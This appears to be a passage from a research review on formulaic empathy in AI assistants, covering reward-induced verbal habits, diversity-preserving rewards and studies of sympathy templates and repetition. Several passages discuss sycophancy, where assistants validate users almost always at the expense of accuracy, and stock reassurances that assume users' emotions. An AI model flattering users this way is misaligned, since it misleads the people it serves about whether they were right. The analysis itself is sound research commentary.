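A different prompt can sometimes recover the lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five replies with a probability for each, instead of the single reply an ordinary prompt asks for. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with this prompt and 24 percent with the ordinary one. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but they tested suppressing the model's written reasoning, not asking for several replies.

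### Counting goblins

The best documented case of a reward spreading a verbal habit involves creature words rather than sympathy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality scored replies with creature words higher than replies to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7 percent of their mentions of "goblin".

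As mentions of goblins rose under the Nerdy instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI then used some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and found many goblins in that data, along with raccoons, trolls and pigeons. A reward can therefore spread a habit in two ways, first directly and then through likelihood training on the resulting replies. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" could spread the same way, though nobody has published a similar analysis of it.

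OpenAI's account partly supports the premise about evaluation. A single goblin was harmless, even charming, and no ordinary test score revealed the problem. But the company did eventually compare replies across conversations, counting several verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. It included "goblin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for it. Use of the word had risen by 175 percent, but that didn't look alarming at the time, and the cause was found only after another rise with GPT-5.4. So developers can make such counts, but they have to know what to count. A word is easy to search for and an apology only slightly harder, but someone has to label the moves in replies before their order can be counted.

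### Rewards that pay for variety

Several recent methods change the reward so that equally good replies survive together. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good reply and take the most probable good reply as an anchor. Every other good reply receives the anchor's reward plus

β × (log of the anchor's starting probability − log of its own)

Suppose the model starts out giving the formula a probability of 10 percent and a specific reply 1 percent, both pass the threshold, and the formula scores 0.8. With β at 0.05, the specific reply gets 0.8 + 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.915. The bonus exactly offsets the formula's higher starting probability, so the best possible model uses the two equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues report that training language models and models of chemical molecules this way improved both quality and variety. The threshold has to be reliable, because a strange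 reply that just passes it gets a larger bonus than a sensible one.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the same outcome occurs in a group of samples. Suppose eight replies each score 0.8. If four of them are the formula, each of those four gets 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, while a reply that appears once gets 0.8 / 0.125, or 6.4. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region and their version found all four. At the method's stable point, however, probability is proportional to reward, so a poor reply that scores 0.2 is still produced a quarter as often as one that scores 0.8. The method also needs a rule for when two replies count as the same outcome. If the rule is identical wording, a reworded apology counts as a new outcome, which is the loophole Li, Feng and colleagues had found in earlier penalties. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026)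 instead trains a model with special tokens, each of which selects a different way of answering, and checks that the model keeps its general abilities.

All three methods vary the replies to one message. If each message has its own good replies and the formula suits every message, making the good replies equally common would reduce the formula but not remove it. The good replies could also all still follow the same template. PARTNER's mutual-information reward targets the right quantity, but a model can easily earn it by paraphrasing, whatever order its moves come in. To reduce a template, developers would have to apply the reward to the sequence of moves and ensure that the model chose the sequence to suit the person, since moves shuffled at random would look just as varied.

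## How current assistants express sympathy

In April 2026, Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the order of moves in 3,265 replies by six language models and 1,290 by people, all answering Reddit posts from users who wanted support. The sympathy template they describe fits most of the models' replies but fewer than half of the human ones.

### Ten kinds of move

The first of two studies used 101 posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered every post, and 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. Human coders then marked which words in each reply belonged to which of ten tactics. The second study used 1,000 posts and three later models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Its human replies were the most upvoted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and another language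 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the tactics.

| Letter | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| V | Validation | "You're not overreacting" |
| P | Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| E | Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" |
| R | Reappraisal | "That was out of your control" |
| A | Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
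| I | Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| – | Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |
| – | Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| – | Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" |

The last three have no letter here because the template leaves them out. Consecutive uses of the same tactic count as one letter, such as a single A for several pieces of advice in a row, so each reply becomes a short string of letters.

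### Decoding one reply

The template uses the notation of regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns. Square brackets list the moves allowed at a given point. A plus sign means one or more of them in any order, a question mark means one or none, and a caret marks the start of the reply. The full template is

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the person who flew into rages over a video game fits it as follows:

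| Part of the template | What matches it in the reply |
|---|---|
| `^X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | The player's rage and frustration, then "It's understandable to" feel passionate about the game |
| `[XE]?` | "but it's concerning that" |
| `[AIP]+` | The game is leading to extreme reactions and self-harm |
| `[VXER]+` | Praise for recognising the problem, then "It's great that" |
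| `[AIP]+` | The player enjoys the game; suggestions about time limits, breathing, exercise and self-talk |
| `[VXER]+` | Everyone has bad luck, and "it's okay to lose" |
| `[AIP]+` | Suggestions to talk to someone trusted or see a therapist |

The template covers 80.8 percent of the moves in the reply but not its closing remarks, which include a reminder that the player's well-being matters more than any game.

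### How many replies fit

In the next table, "opening" means the first four parts of the template. A reply fits the full template if it goes through all eight parts or ends earlier at an allowed stopping point. For replies that fit, the last column gives the average share of their moves that the template covers.

| Writers | Fit the opening, % | Fit the full template, % | Moves covered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
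| Psychology graduates | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Redditors | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues found the template by searching the replies in the first study, so its good fit to those replies is partly a result of how they found it. The second study is a fairer test because it used new posts and models. The fit hardly changed between versions of Llama, while Qwen went from the best fit to the worst.

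The template is looser than it looks, because `[AIP]+` stands for advice, information or paraphrasing, and a further paraphrase is enough to satisfy it. Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6 percent of its replies and information in 19.6 percent, yet 87.9 percent of its replies fit the opening, so at least 13.7 percent must fit it without containing either. Picking moves at random from the ten, never the same one twice in a row, would produce a sequence that fits the opening about 8 percent of the time. The Redditors, at 11.7 percent, are not far above this rough baseline, but every model is.

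Part of the gap between models and people comes from self-disclosure. Redditors talked about their own experiences in 68.2 percent of their comments and the psychology graduates in 17.2 percent of their replies, while the models in the first study never did. No bracket in the template allows self-disclosure, so a comment that starts "I went through this last year" doesn't match the template from the first move. An assistant has no such experience to describe, and inventing one would be worse than following a template.

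The two groups also differed in other ways. The researchers asked the psychology graduates to write as a close friend would and to give their best empathetic response. The Redditors had chosen to answer a stranger, and other users had voted their comments to the top. Some of the graduates may also have used AI, since the researchers removed only the obvious cases. So neither 40 percent nor 6 percent is a general figure for how often people write this way. A search for patterns in the Redditors' comments alone might find that they have their own template, perhaps one that begins with a personal story.

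The labels are approximate too. When three coders labelled the same replies, turning one coder's sequence into another's took an average of 3.7 changes, and the sequences averaged 10.6 moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weakest at identifying reappraisal, emotional expression and validation. Many such errors don't affect whether a reply fits the template, because the template often allows those moves in the same place.

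### Specific words, familiar moves

Between 95 and 100 percent of each model's replies contained a paraphrase of the post, so a reader could probably tell which post most of them answer. Picking out one post from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. CEM, however, often gave the same reply to different prompts.

The choice of moves reveals much less about the post. A move that appears in nearly every reply conveys almost nothing about it. GPT-4o paraphrased in 99.3 percent of its replies and validated in 96.0 percent, so the entropy of these choices limits what they can convey to 0.06 and 0.24 bits, respectively. It gave advice in 55.2 percent, which allows up to 0.99 bits. Whether it gave advice may have depended on the post or varied at random. To tell which, one would have to compare how often it advised people with different kinds of trouble.

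In the first study, questions appeared in only 5.9 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9 percent of Llama 3.1's and about 1 percent of Qwen2.5's. This may be partly because each model wrote a single reply, with no chance of an answer. The models were also told to write 100 to 150 words, while the people had no limit. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the psychology graduates', but the target length may still have encouraged the models to write compact, complete letters of advice.

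The models and the graduates ranked the ten tactics in nearly the same order of frequency, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, but the models used the common tactics more consistently. The graduates paraphrased in 91.0 percent of their replies and the models in 97 to 100 percent. Searching for the most probable reply had a similar effect on wording in the early systems, but this similarity doesn't identify the cause. The study tested six finished assistants and no versions that had skipped reward training, so it can't show whether rewards produced the template.

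### What readers thought

In the first study, 500 people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The psychology graduates averaged 3.71, GPT-4 Turbo 4.18, Llama 3.1 4.14 and Qwen2.5 4.20. Length doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 averaged only 147 words and still scored higher than the graduates. The result matches most earlier work. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews, one of which found that all 19 comparisons favoured AI and the other that 13 of 15 studies did.

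They suggest that the template is a reason for the high ratings. That is plausible but untested, and the models' replies may also have been clearer or more attentive to the post. Comparing the graduates' replies with each other would be one way to check. If readers like the template itself, the 40 percent that fit it should have scored higher than the other 60 percent.

The ratings also apply to a narrow situation. Each rater saw four to eight replies to other people's problems, and so had little chance to notice a pattern. Users of an assistant also know that they are talking to an AI, and in other experiments, people rated a reply as less empathic when told that an AI wrote it.

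### Newer models in conversation

Newer models have since replaced all six. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, first posted in March 2026 and later revised) tests models in conversation, including some more recent ones. In its main experiment, 968 people practised comforting GPT-4o, which played someone who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. The researchers then put four models in the participants' place and ran 100 conversations with each.

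A language model scored every conversation on six behaviours. It added the ratings for validating emotions, showing understanding and encouraging the person to say more, then subtracted those for unwanted advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself. Out of a possible 12, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11.58, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11.49, GPT-5.1 11.27 and GPT-4o 8.57. The human participants ranged from −11 to 12 before coaching.

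To measure uniformity, Kumar and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the most similar message from another conversation about the same trouble. A message's novelty is 1 minus that similarity. The models averaged between 0.178 and 0.203, and a random sample of people averaged about 0.44. People in the top tenth for empathy fell in between, at 0.35 to 0.38, so they also sounded more alike than the random sample did.

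This comparison exaggerates how uniform a model's writing is, because the 100 model conversations all come from one model, while the human ones come from many people. One person who comforted the same bereaved partner 20 times would repeat things too. But the comparison reflects how people use assistants, since a single model answers many users who might otherwise have heard from different friends. The comparison measures only how similar the replies to the same trouble are, so a model could score very low on novelty and still give completely different replies to a job loss and a death.

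Kumar and colleagues also sorted each sentence into kinds of content they had found in the participants' messages. The table shows how often some of these kinds occurred, as percentages of all labels assigned.

| Content | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing sympathy | 7.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Validating emotions | 10.8 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
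| Encouraging the person to say more | 15.3 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| Giving advice | 18.9 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The first row includes "I'm so sorry" and similar phrases. All four models used them less than people did, and GPT-5.1 rarely used them. Validation has replaced them as the standard response, and the three newer models use it at nearly three times the human share. The labels are approximate because every sentence received the two closest ones, even if neither fitted well.

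Assistants ask few questions in single replies, but they ask more in these conversations. The three newer models had a median rating of 5 out of 5 for encouraging the person to say more, and 1 for unwanted advice. GPT-4o had 4 and 3. All four received the same short instruction to be concise, responsive and conversational, so the difference between GPT-4o and the others must come from the models. The instruction and the chance of an answer may explain the greater number of questions overall as much as the models do.

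People still use the old stock expression of sympathy, but seldom as a whole message. Of the 16,975 messages participants wrote, 13 consisted entirely of "I am so sorry to hear that" and another 13 of "I'm sorry to hear that".

### From one turn to the next

A template that seems natural in one reply may become tiresome when repeated in the next. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) labelled the same ten tactics in 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They compared these with 50 conversations in which the supporter was a person. Human supporters repeated a tactic in their next turn 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 56 percent for the models.

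BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, did not detect this. Scores were 0.865 for consecutive human turns and about 0.86 for the models. Two replies can both validate and advise while discussing different things, so a measure of content need not rate them as especially similar.

The doubling partly reflects the models' longer replies, which use more tactics. The human supporters averaged 21 words and two tactics a turn, while two small Qwen3 models that Zhan and colleagues also tested averaged about 70 to 75 words and 4.5 to 4.7 tactics. A supporter who picked two of the ten tactics at random each turn would repeat a given tactic 20 percent of the time, and picking 4.5 would raise that to 45 percent. The Qwen3 models repeated tactics 51 and 57 percent of the time, so most of their gap with people could come from using more tactics in longer replies. There is also some evidence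 of real persistence, since in the older models a tactic was much more likely to appear if the previous turn had contained it, while for people the previous turn made little difference.

Users rated their experience in 69 of the conversations. Those whose assistant repeated its tactics more were less willing to use it again, with a correlation of −0.29. This was the only statistically significant correlation of eight, so it could easily be chance. But it is consistent with the live tests of early chatbots, in which workers ranked the more repetitive ones lower.

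Zhan and colleagues tried to reduce the repetition by training the Qwen3 models with a reward for empathic quality plus a bonus for choosing different tactics from the previous turn. In the larger model, repetition fell from 57 to 42 percent, whereas the quality reward alone raised it to 67. A language model also rated the replies as more empathic, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 3.75 before training. A prompt listing the tactics already used was enough to reduce repetition to 40 percent, but it left the empathy score almost unchanged at 3.78.

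These figures, like Lee and colleagues' counts, come from replayed conversations, so the model never had to follow up its own earlier replies. The model's replies were also more than twice as long after training, which may have raised its score.

### "You're not broken"

OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT. On March 3, 2026, it updated ChatGPT's most-used model, focusing on tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), says that problems in these areas "don't always show up in benchmarks" and credits user feedback for the changes. 9to5Mac quotes the company as admitting that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. The new model was meant to use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." According to 9to5Google, OpenAI's own example of the old style was "you're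 not broken, and it's not just you".

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when they asked for information and ChatGPT treated them as if they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions. These complaints show that people notice a stock reassurance once they have seen it often enough, and that some resent it. They don't show how often ChatGPT used such phrases or how many other users found them comforting.

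The reassuring phrases that current assistants use are riskier than "I'm sorry to hear that", which implies only that something bad has happened. "Take a breath" implies that the person is agitated, and "you're not broken" implies that they feared they were. Someone who wanted a fact about a medicine has to read a guess about their feelings first. Early chatbots made a similar mistake when they apologised for good news, but these reassurances can offend even when the news is bad.

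### Is a well-liked template a fault?

The best argument for a template is that people sometimes write bad replies to others in distress. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, 22 percent of participants' messages gave unwanted advice, dismissed the person's feelings or turned the conversation to the writer. A model that reliably starts by acknowledging the problem avoids much of this. It hardly matters to someone who writes once that thousands of others received a reply with the same structure.

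Some uniformity may also be a sign of skill. The most empathic participants gave less novel replies than the rest, and the psychology graduates followed the template far more often than the Redditors, although training was not the only difference between the two groups. Kumar and colleagues describe empathic communication as a "learnable idiom", a set of conventional moves that show understanding and care. On this view, an assistant that uses these conventions does what a trained counsellor does, and its replies don't need to be original.

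Variety can even make replies worse. Besides rewarding models for changing tactics between turns, Zhan and colleagues tried rewarding them for using many tactics in one reply. The larger model came to use almost nine of the ten tactics each time, and its empathy score fell below its starting level. Its rating for self-centredness rose from 1.1 to 4.2 out of 5, perhaps because using nearly every tactic meant talking about itself.

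The first argument against the template is that people learn little from validation they always receive. A friend's assurance that your anger was reasonable is informative if that friend sometimes disagrees with you. GPT-4o validated the writer in 96 percent of its replies, so its approval gives the writer almost no reason to think that they were in the right. Gueorguieva and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They cite research in which training a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. An assistant can validate a feeling without endorsing what the person did about it, but a reader in the middle of a quarrel may not notice the difference.

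A template can also suit a situation but not the person in it. One recently bereaved user may want practical help with the funeral, and another may want to talk about their father. Both would probably accept a paraphrase followed by validation, though perhaps neither would ask for it. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that an assistant which remembers past conversations might learn such preferences. They tested models without any memory or persona, so the replies regular users receive may come to differ from those in the study.

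Research practice can reinforce the template. *ER-EDF*, the September 2026 project on spoken dialogue, compares its systems' output with two sets of reference replies. *ER-EDF* warns that replies centred on emotional support may become formulaic, so it adds a second set meant to sound more natural. But the prompt for the natural set also asks for a brief acknowledgement of feelings and "one small next step", while the other prompt asks for explicit validation and a gentle follow-up. Both sets therefore follow an order the researchers fixed in advance. The project uses these replies only for evaluation, so its systems don't learn from them directly. Still, a system that acknowledges feelings and then makes a suggestion will tend to score better than one that simply asks what happened, and any later team that trains on the replies would teach its systems the formula.

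Human judges preferred both sets to the original lines in 84 to 88 percent of comparisons. The originals were easy to beat, since they came from acted dialogues and the sitcom *Friends*, and many were not meant to be kind.

The last worry is that people will start to write like assistants, or expect their friends to. Gueorguieva and colleagues raise this possibility, and Kumar and colleagues offer some early evidence against it. In the Kumar study, participants who received feedback from an AI coach between conversations became more empathic, but they used the template's opening no more often in their third conversation (12.6 percent) than in their first (13.0 percent). Their messages also stayed about as varied as those of participants without a coach. In about a quarter of conversations, the coached participants reused at least three consecutive words from the coach's examples, such as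 "it sounds like".

However, the session took about 20 minutes, and the coach advised participants on how to reply instead of comforting them. Someone who confides in an assistant every evening for a year sees the template far more often, and as the person being consoled.
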